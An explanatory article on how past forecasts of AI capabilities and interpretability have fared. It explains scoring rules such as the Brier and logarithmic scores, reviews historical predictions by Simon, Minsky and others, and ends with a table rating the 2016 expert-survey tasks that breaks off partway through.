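# Ten-year forecasts of AI research: how past predictions about capabilities and interpretability have held up

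## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) research is a statement about what researchers or their machines will achieve and by when. Scientists have published them since the 1950s. Most concern capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. A smaller number, nearly all recent, concern interpretability, which is research that explains a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings.

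A capability forecast predicts when AI systems will be able to do a stated task or reach a stated test score. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines would fold laundry as well as a shop employee, and when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive. The survey defined HLMI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other capability forecasts name a benchmark, a fixed test that developers run on their systems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. The research organisation METR instead reports a task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

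An interpretability forecast predicts what people will be able to explain, such as "By 2030, researchers will be able to tell from a language model's internal activity alone whether it is lying." Anyone can check the laundry forecast by giving the machine some laundry. The lying forecast is harder to check because someone has to examine the model's internals and then persuade others that the explanation is right. Capabilities and interpretability also needn't advance together. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

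### The vocabulary of interpretability

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before and passes the result through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Training means adjusting the weights.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. For example, they found neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that fire for curves at one orientation and stop firing as the curve rotates. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that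 connect them. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining features for wheels and windows. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation in this way.

Many neurons, unlike the curve detectors, respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. These neurons, called polysemantic, make circuits hard to interpret because if one with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

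The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a network small enough to draw, with five features to store in two dimensions. When each feature was present in most inputs, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

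The overlap makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so one fully active feature makes each of its neighbours look 31% active. This interference is tolerable as long as two features seldom appear together. Adding dimensions helps a lot, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons at any moment, and far fewer neurons than features. Researchers still dispute whether large language models work this way.

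A probe, one of two common tools for finding features, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen concept from a network's activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons. If their average activations on text about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, the line from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and new activations close to it suggest cats. A probe finds only the concept researchers chose. It also detects correlation, so a successful probe for lying does not show that the network uses that information.

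A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into many rarely active, hopefully readable parts, without anyone choosing a concept beforehand. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. In a sparse one, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, the middle layer is much wider than the layer under study, and training pushes nearly all of it to zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each unit still active means one thing, but often it doesn't. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an SAE may spread one concept over several units or merge several concepts into one unit, and it mainly shows what a network represents at one point and little about how later layers transform it.

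### Dates, probabilities and intervals

The crudest forecast is a single date, such as "machines will do this by 2032." It is also the hardest to score fairly, because the forecaster might mean a best guess or a near-certainty. A probability by a date, such as "30% by the end of 2030," removes that ambiguity. A median with an interval gives probabilities for a range of dates. For example, a forecaster might give a median of the end of 2032 and an 80% interval from the end of 2028 to the end of 2044. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two sides, this means a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2044. A straight line between the first two points gives an estimate of 30% by the end of 2030.

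The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, notes that thresholding often turns one type of forecast into another. Going from a full range of dates to one probability is easy. The reverse requires an assumption about how the chance changes over time, and that assumption can matter more than the forecast. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 gives a 20% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast distance, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns, is four years. If the yearly chance is constant, it must be about 5.4%, since 0.946⁴ is about 0.8, and the median falls in 2039. If the yearly chance instead doubles every two years, as it might in an accelerating field, the same 20% implies a median in 2033. A reader can therefore infer rather little from "20% by 2030" about what the forecaster expects in the following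 decade.

### From a vague claim to a resolution criterion

"We will understand how models work" lacks a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether a forecast came true, so it is not yet a forecast, even with a date attached. The problem is the word "understand", and replacing it with the field's technical terms helps less than one might expect. A rule such as "researchers will have identified all of a model's features" fails because, as Elhage and colleagues concede, a feature is hard to define satisfactorily.

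Sharkey and colleagues offer a way out. They define understanding a network's decision-making by what the knowledge allows people to do: predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some practical goal with it. Prediction is something a referee can mark. A usable version of the claim might run like this:

> By 31 December 2030, a research team will publish a method that produces written explanations of a language model from its weights and activations. The model must have ranked in the top ten on a named public index in the year before the test. Judges who read the explanations must correctly predict the model's answers to at least 80% of 1,000 new yes-or-no prompts, while judges who see only examples of its past behaviour must reach no more than 65%. A panel named today will decide whether this has happened. If nobody runs the test, the answer is no.

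Each clause closes a loophole. The index prevents a result on a toy network from counting as success. The comparison group matters because a clever judge can predict a lot about a model just from watching it. Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparison with rival methods as the highest standard for interpretability tools. The last sentence covers a case that forecasters regularly forget, in which the capability may exist but nobody has checked.

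The vague claim could be rewritten in other, equally defensible ways that would give different results. One test is whether people can replace part of a network with something they built from their own explanation of it. Olah and colleagues succeeded by that standard in 2020, when they set the weights of a curve detector by hand and closely mimicked the original. Another test is how well a model works when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its internal activity. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, running on the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million units, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. By these tests, the vague claim is true of a few neurons in an image network and false of GPT-4. A forecaster who never chose between these readings can claim to have been right either way, which is a good reason to give such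 forecasts no credit.

The rule above is precise, but its 80% threshold is arbitrary, and a method could pass the test without giving anyone the kind of insight the original claim was about.

### Calibration, discrimination and scores

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster has good discrimination if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, which is possible without good calibration, just as good calibration is possible without good discrimination.

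*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasters discriminated well but were badly overconfident. Someone who knew only that it rains on three days in ten, and who gave 30% every day, would be perfectly calibrated over the long run but would not discriminate at all. Three in ten is a base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, similar things happened in the past. The past cases used to calculate it are the reference class.

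A score combines both qualities in one number. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the two most common scores, and for both of them lower is better:

- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln p if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

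Here are three invented forecasts, scored by hand.

| Forecast for the end of a given year | p | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system scores 80% on a named mathematics exam | 0.90 | Happened | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 |
| A team rebuilds a named circuit by hand without loss of performance | 0.60 | Did not happen | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 | −ln 0.40 = 0.92 |
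| An AI system wins a named programming contest | 0.20 | Happened | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 | −ln 0.20 = 1.61 |
| Average | | | 0.34 | 0.88 |

Always saying 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69, so this forecaster did worse than somebody with no opinion, mostly because of one bad miss. The logarithmic score penalizes such misses more heavily. Had the forecaster given the contest 1%, the Brier score for that line would have risen from 0.64 to 0.98, and the logarithmic score from 1.61 to 4.61. At 0%, the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic score is infinite. The choice of score matters because the two can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Researchers also use tournaments on sites like these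 to identify superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record.

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they actually believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster's real belief is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term. The other term reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. Some scores that look more obvious don't reward honest forecasts in this way. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists one of them, the absolute loss, alongside the Brier and logarithmic scores. The absolute loss is the distance between p and y, and it rewards exaggerated confidence. Under it, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

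Even a proper score means little on its own. Brier's paper includes ten rain forecasts that score 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the errors for rain and for no rain. (The version in the table gives half that score.) Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. A skill score measures the improvement over such a reference forecast. Here it is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference.

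A very good Brier score on a list of unlikely events may not show any forecasting skill. If each event has a 5% chance, a forecaster who says 5% every time will average a score of about 0.05 without any insight into which ones will happen. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) cautions that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. It may therefore be impossible to rank two people who answered different questions about AI in different years.

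The continuous ranked probability score applies to forecasts that cover a range of dates. It adds up the Brier scores for "by this date" across every possible date. If a forecast names one date with certainty, the score is the size of the error in years, so single-date forecasts can be compared with forecasts that gave intervals.

### Judging old forecasts

The formulas require a fair sample of forecasts, which the history of AI rarely provides. People remember predictions that were badly wrong or surprisingly right. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasts came true, but later writers retell 20 of the 40 failures and only 10 of the 60 successes. Their readers see 30 forecasts with a hit rate of one in three, and cannot tell from those 30 that the true rate was 60%. Researchers can avoid this bias by working from lists fixed before the outcomes were known, such as a survey's full set of questions, and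 by treating anthologies of famous predictions as stories about individual forecasters.

Scoring forecasts before their target dates also distorts the record. A forecast of "50% by 2040" has not failed just because the event hasn't happened by 2026. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning the observer knows only that the waiting time is longer than some amount. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave each of ten milestones a median arrival date of 2030 and a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If three have arrived by then, that is what the forecast implied. But someone who looks only at those three will conclude that the forecaster was years too cautious, and someone who counts the other seven as failures will conclude that the forecaster was far too bold.

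Open cases can still be scored this way if the forecaster gave probabilities for intermediate dates. Each of the seven milestones that hasn't arrived adds −ln 0.70, or 0.36, to the logarithmic score for the end of 2026. A forecast that gives only a probability for "by 2040" can't be scored this way. Before 2040, it can be settled only if the milestone arrives, so scoring only the settled forecasts of this type favours forecasters who gave high probabilities.

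Finally, outcomes within one field move together. A better training method or a surge of investment can bring a dozen milestones forward in the same year, and a forecaster who didn't foresee it will be wrong about all twelve. Thirty milestones are then far fewer than thirty independent tests. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation r, the effective number of independent tests among n milestones is

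n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Thirty milestones with a correlation of 0.3, an illustrative value, are equivalent to about three independent ones. Suppose a forecaster gave all thirty a 50% chance and 21 happened. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error of the hit rate would be 9 percentage points, and a rate of 70% would be decent evidence that the forecaster had been too cautious. With the correlation, the standard error is 28 points, so the result could easily be luck. Asking more people about the same thirty milestones doesn't fix this, because their forecasts would be scored against the same outcomes. Forecasts from different periods and about different kinds of progress do help, but AI research has only a few decades of them.

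## How did famous dated predictions about AI turn out?

The best-known dated forecasts about AI come from a banquet speech that Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, with whom he was building some of the first AI programs, and it was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon made four predictions about what computers would do within ten years, and none had clearly come true by November 1967.

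Simon's prediction that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997. Sullivan (1997) pointed out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post from a few months after the match, that no official title was at stake, though most people thought Kasparov was the best human player. According to Gobet's obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, Simon considered the delay a rather small error. He was more bothered that Deep Blue won mainly by brute-force search, because he and Newell had based their forecast on progress with selective, humanlike reasoning.

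Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The closest match Sullivan found was from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that Robbins algebras are Boolean, a problem that had puzzled mathematicians for 60 years. If proving the theorem is enough, the prediction took 39 years to come true. But Herbert Robbins had posed the problem in the 1930s, so the program didn't discover the theorem. If the computer must do that too, the date probably moves into the 2020s, and mathematicians can still disagree about which result was important enough.

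The music prediction was that critics would accept a computer's compositions as having considerable aesthetic value. Nobody can say when this came true, because the prediction didn't specify which critics or how many. Simon mentioned in the same speech that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and that a competent judge had found the results interesting, so a lenient evaluator could have called the prediction true on the day he made it.

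Simon's remaining prediction was that within ten years most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or at least qualitative statements about such programs. This hasn't happened. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, and Gobet writes that Simon lived to see his kind of psychology lose ground to neural-network models and then to neuroscience. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the prediction without the closing words about programs, so a theory need only consist of qualitative statements. Most theories in psychology already did, so the shortened prediction was already true when Simon gave the speech.

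In an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That view is defensible if the predictions are judged only on what computers would eventually do. But he had said "within ten years", and the chess prediction, the easiest of the four to score, took four times that long to come true.

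### What Simon and Minsky actually said

People quote Simon even more often for saying that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. They usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The prediction was wrong whether it was due in 1985 or 1980. However, Muehlhauser read the passage in context and doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

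This reading seems a little generous. Comparative advantage concerns which work is cheapest to leave to people, and people could have it even if machines could do everything. Simon's capability forecast failed, but his separate forecast about employment has held up much better.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may deserve a better reputation as a forecaster than he has. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser found many other reasons to distrust the article. Brad Darrach, who wrote it, misspelled the name of the robot it described, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could survey the moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight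 corridor.

Minsky later said that he had agreed at the time with a colleague, John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system was between four and four hundred years away. Muehlhauser couldn't find either man saying anything like this before 1977, so Minsky may have misremembered in his own favor. Minsky did write in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast was wrong by the 1990s.

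The mathematician I. J. Good is less famous, but his predictions are easier to score because he gave ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 11 years his central date had moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994, and neither machine arrived within its range.

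### Was the whole field over-optimistic?

Muehlhauser investigated whether AI researchers have always promised too much. If they have, today's forecasts might deserve less trust by default. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and traced many predictions to their original sources. His impression, which is not based on a count, is that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that.

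Muehlhauser argues that the boom of the early 1980s, which looks like a counterexample, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. One of them, which configured orders for new computers, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the top of the boom, to warn their colleagues about inflated expectations. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser used contains only three predictions published from 1971 to 1992 that gave a date for something like HLMI, all based on extrapolating computer power.

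Some of Simon and Minsky's contemporaries were more skeptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected nothing spectacular from neural networks for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. When Minsky offered some optimistic bets at a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait to collect. Most early AI papers gave no dates. Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had studied the question for more than 40 hours at the time, but might have believed the hype with less than 15. He admits that he can't really know this, because he already knew the outcome when he read the material.

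Polls are better evidence about the field as a whole because they include people who had no wish to publish a prediction. Three polls from before 2016 are worth comparing.

| Poll | Respondents | Median for human-level machine intelligence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | 50 years (2022) | Missed |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 participants | More than 50 years (after 2056) | Open |
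| Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* | 170 of 549 people invited in 2012–13 | 2040, for a 50% chance | Open |

Michie ran his poll at the end of the period that Muehlhauser identifies as the peak of hype, yet his respondents were not especially hopeful. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. (Müller and Bostrom also print Michie's results as percentages, but their numbers add up to 62 and look like head counts.) Only the 42%, the largest group, have not turned out to be wrong.

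Respondents at AI@50, a meeting at Dartmouth College to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, were even more pessimistic. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". Only 7% expected it within 25 years. If HLMI arrives before 2056, 50 years after the meeting, most respondents will have been too pessimistic.

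Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI more loosely than the later surveys did, requiring only that a machine do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. HLMI did not arrive by 2022, an outcome the median respondent considered 90% likely, so the forecast counts as a small success. The sample was lopsided, with 72 of the 170 responses coming from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a community committed to building human-level systems, and only 29 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The median 50% date among those 29 was 2050.

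### A collection of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most cited study of a large set of individual AI predictions. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 on behalf of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and, where available, the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of human-level AI.

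Two results became well known. Forecasters tended to predict success 16 to 25 years ahead, as in 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). The two groups' predictions were also so similar that expertise seemed to add nothing. A third result deserved more attention than it got. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which counts against the popular joke that AI researchers predict success just in time to save them from dying.

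The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. As far as she could tell, Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each forecaster arrived at the date, and they agreed with her. One value in that column was "expert authority", which roughly meant an expert's unexplained intuition. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Good, were in both groups.

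Armstrong then counted the data again using four better categories. The share of predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. He still thought every group but the last tended to favour that range. However, the groups are tiny, and the differences between them are larger than the original paper suggested.

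The cluster also depends on how one interprets the predictions. "Within 40 years" could mean a deadline of 40 years, or a range whose midpoint, 20 years, is in the middle of the cluster. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, instead recorded the first year in which each forecaster implied that AI was more likely than not. The group also removed duplicates, survey summaries and some other entries, which cut the collection to 65. Among the remaining predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

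These people are not a random sample. About 70% of the 65 belonged to one of three groups, by Muehlhauser's count: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a prediction also tend to have something exciting to announce. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later.

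### Were they wrong before, so they are wrong now?

Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. When plotted by how many years ahead their dates were set, these looked much like the whole collection, so the two inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people predict human-level AI, ten of them in 10 years, ten in 20 and ten in 30. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two-thirds of those from 1990 and one-third of those from 2000. Ten-year predictions make up half of the 60 failures but only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the whole set. If the timelines are similar,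 the newer predictions must differ from the old ones.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI similarly far in the future. The largest gap between the two groups was about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the median of 30 years. If they came from the same distribution as the rest, the probability of that would be 1.6% (one half to the sixth power). So the founders were probably unusually optimistic in public, though the respondents to Michie's much larger poll were not.

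It can be rational to keep predicting that AI is about 20 or 30 years away even as time passes, as people did in both 1990 and 2010. Someone who thinks human-level AI depends on an unpredictable insight, with a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, will always have a median forecast of 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala make the related point that people can estimate how long hard work will take, as with the release date of a video game, but hardly anyone tries to predict when mathematicians will settle a famous conjecture.

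The 15 failures are also far from independent, since each was judged by whether human-level AI had arrived by 2012. Someone could have compiled a similar list of failed predictions about powered flight in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers flew.

The old failures are still a reason to distrust researchers' intuition, which was usually the method behind them. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback, but forecasters of human-level AI may wait decades for any. In five later case studies, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. AI Impacts considers AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative. It finds only two plausible substantial biases, both towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are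 more likely to be published. These findings support moving a published date some years later, but not ignoring it, and they have little bearing on anonymous surveys.

### What a system can do and when people will use it

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025, and many hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies. By then regulators had approved hundreds of AI products for medical imaging, some of which match radiologists at spotting a particular condition.

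Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of reading images. Even for that task, his prediction was too early for most kinds of scan. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on software taking over the rest of the job, including talking to other doctors and performing procedures, and on hospitals, insurers and regulators letting it work alone.

Self-driving capability arrived later than predicted. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls. Tesla missed the date. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was operating within fixed areas of several American cities. A car that can drive itself within those areas may not be able to cross the country.

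*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats capability and deployment as separate stages. Regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of workplaces can delay deployment long after a system works. Electricity, for example, took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. AI researchers seem to expect a long delay too. In a survey the report cites, their median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Others expect highly capable systems to overcome many of the obstacles themselves, and point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

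Forecasts of what AI can do should be scored separately from forecasts of how widely it will be used. The number of working radiologists doesn't show whether software reads scans better than they do, and a successful drive to New York in 2017 wouldn't have shown that anybody could hail a driverless taxi there.

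## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been since 2016?

Surveys leave a complete list of questions to score, unlike collections of famous predictions. The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the first round, researchers gave dates for 32 specific tasks, and most of those dates have passed.

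*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the organisers of that round wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. Some respondents named the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

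For HLMI, the organisers turned each person's three answers into a complete forecast by fitting a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve that gives no probability to the past and can stretch far into the future. They then averaged the curves, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. *2022 ai expert survey results* plots the individual curves from the second round, which vary so widely that almost any combination of date and probability roughly matches somebody's forecast.

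The figures for the 32 tasks are the median answers to each question, with no curve. The organisers gave each participant only a random selection of questions, so each median comes from far fewer than 352 people.

### Levermore's score

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared these medians with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for a laboratory to carry out a task once it became feasible, so he scored the forecasts at 5.5 years. By summing probabilities across the 32 tasks, he estimated that the respondents expected about nine to be done by then. He judged that ten had been done, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. Only eight tasks had reached their median date, and he counted four of those as done.

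To get a Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about, with a minimum of 10%. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten years counted as a 10% forecast. This produced 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%. AI achieved six of the 24 tasks forecast at 10%, and each of those adds 0.81 to the total. The other 18 add 0.01 each. The seven 50% forecasts add 0.25 each, and the 90% forecast, about poker, came true and adds 0.01. The total is 6.8, or 0.21 per task.

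Some copies of the text give the older figure, 0.19. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed his mind about two tasks, deciding that AI had not beaten the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II but could explain its moves in a game, so the count stayed at ten. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not AI succeeds, so the whole increase comes from the 10% forecast about explaining moves.

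Levermore called 0.21 "fairly good", since always saying 50% earns 0.25. A harder benchmark is the 0.22 that someone would have scored by expecting nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved and, not knowing which, giving each a 28% chance. The respondents had some sense of which tasks AI would achieve first. When Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, though that was one random draw and the average over all shuffles is about 0.27. They lost most of this advantage through overconfidence.

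Levermore also tested whether the respondents were generally too hopeful or too cautious by adjusting how long they expected every task to take. Multiplying those times by 1.5 gave a score of 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 gave 0.29. Multiplying and dividing by 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. He concluded that forecasts well outside this range deserve less trust.

His rounding exaggerates the differences. Thirteen tasks had a 10% date of exactly five years, so even a small delay pushed them past the 5.5-year cutoff. Linear interpolation between the stated probabilities gives 0.22 for the forecasts as made, 0.23 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The original dates still do best, but there are too few independent outcomes for their lead over the later dates to mean much.

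One disputed ruling can matter just as much, because changing the outcome of a task forecast at 10% from unmet to met adds 0.025 to the score. For example, the code-writing task required a system to write a simple sorting program in Python when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that OpenAI's Codex had seen such programs in training. Levermore replied that the condition applied to what the system is given during use, and counted the task as met.

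For transcription, AI had to match a typical human listening to varied accents in a noisy place. Levermore reasoned that OpenAI's Whisper must match an ordinary person because it came close to professional transcribers, but a reader who tried it on a noisy recording thought it did worse. Levermore judged that AI had not met the standard for translation, partly because three bilingual friends believed they could beat the machine. He also judged that AI had not met the standard for high-school essays, then accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had done so soon after his cutoff. Including the essay result would have raised the count to 11 and the score to 0.24.

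### The tasks in December 2026

Twenty-eight of the 32 tasks had a median date of 2026 or earlier. The rulings below are a new reading of public results, not Levermore's. A task counts as met only after a public demonstration, so a "no" may mean that no laboratory has tried hard. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how strictly you read the task's wording.

| Task | Median wait from 2016 (years) | Met? | Evidence |
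|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | Yes | Image networks sorted classes absent from their training labels by 2021 |
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert | 5 | Yes | Chatbots with web search do this routinely |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 | Yes | Evaluators at the 2024 WMT contest rated the best systems level with professionals in several language pairs |
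| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | Yes | Chatbots since 2023 |
| Film a scene from a new angle after seeing a video | 10 | Yes | Neural scene-reconstruction methods since 2020 |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech like a typical person | 10 | Yes | Whisper in 2022, and better systems since |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | Yes | Chatbots since late 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 10 | Yes | Chatbots since late 2022 |
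| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 5 | Disputed | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but did not play from video of the screen as required |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 | Disputed | Learned methods sort a billion numbers, but their designers supplied part of the solution |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 8 | Disputed | Detectors can search from one example, but may have met the object in training |
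| Learn a language from subtitled films | 10 | Disputed | Gemini 1.5 learned to translate Kalamang, a language with few speakers, from a grammar book and not from films |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | Disputed | In a 2025 experiment listeners took cloned voices for human almost as often as real ones, but they were not experts |
| Play a random computer game after ten minutes | 10 | Disputed | Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 handled unfamiliar games, but its developers chose them |
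| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | Disputed | Agent57 beat the human baseline on a standard set of 57 games in 2020, but the console had hundreds |
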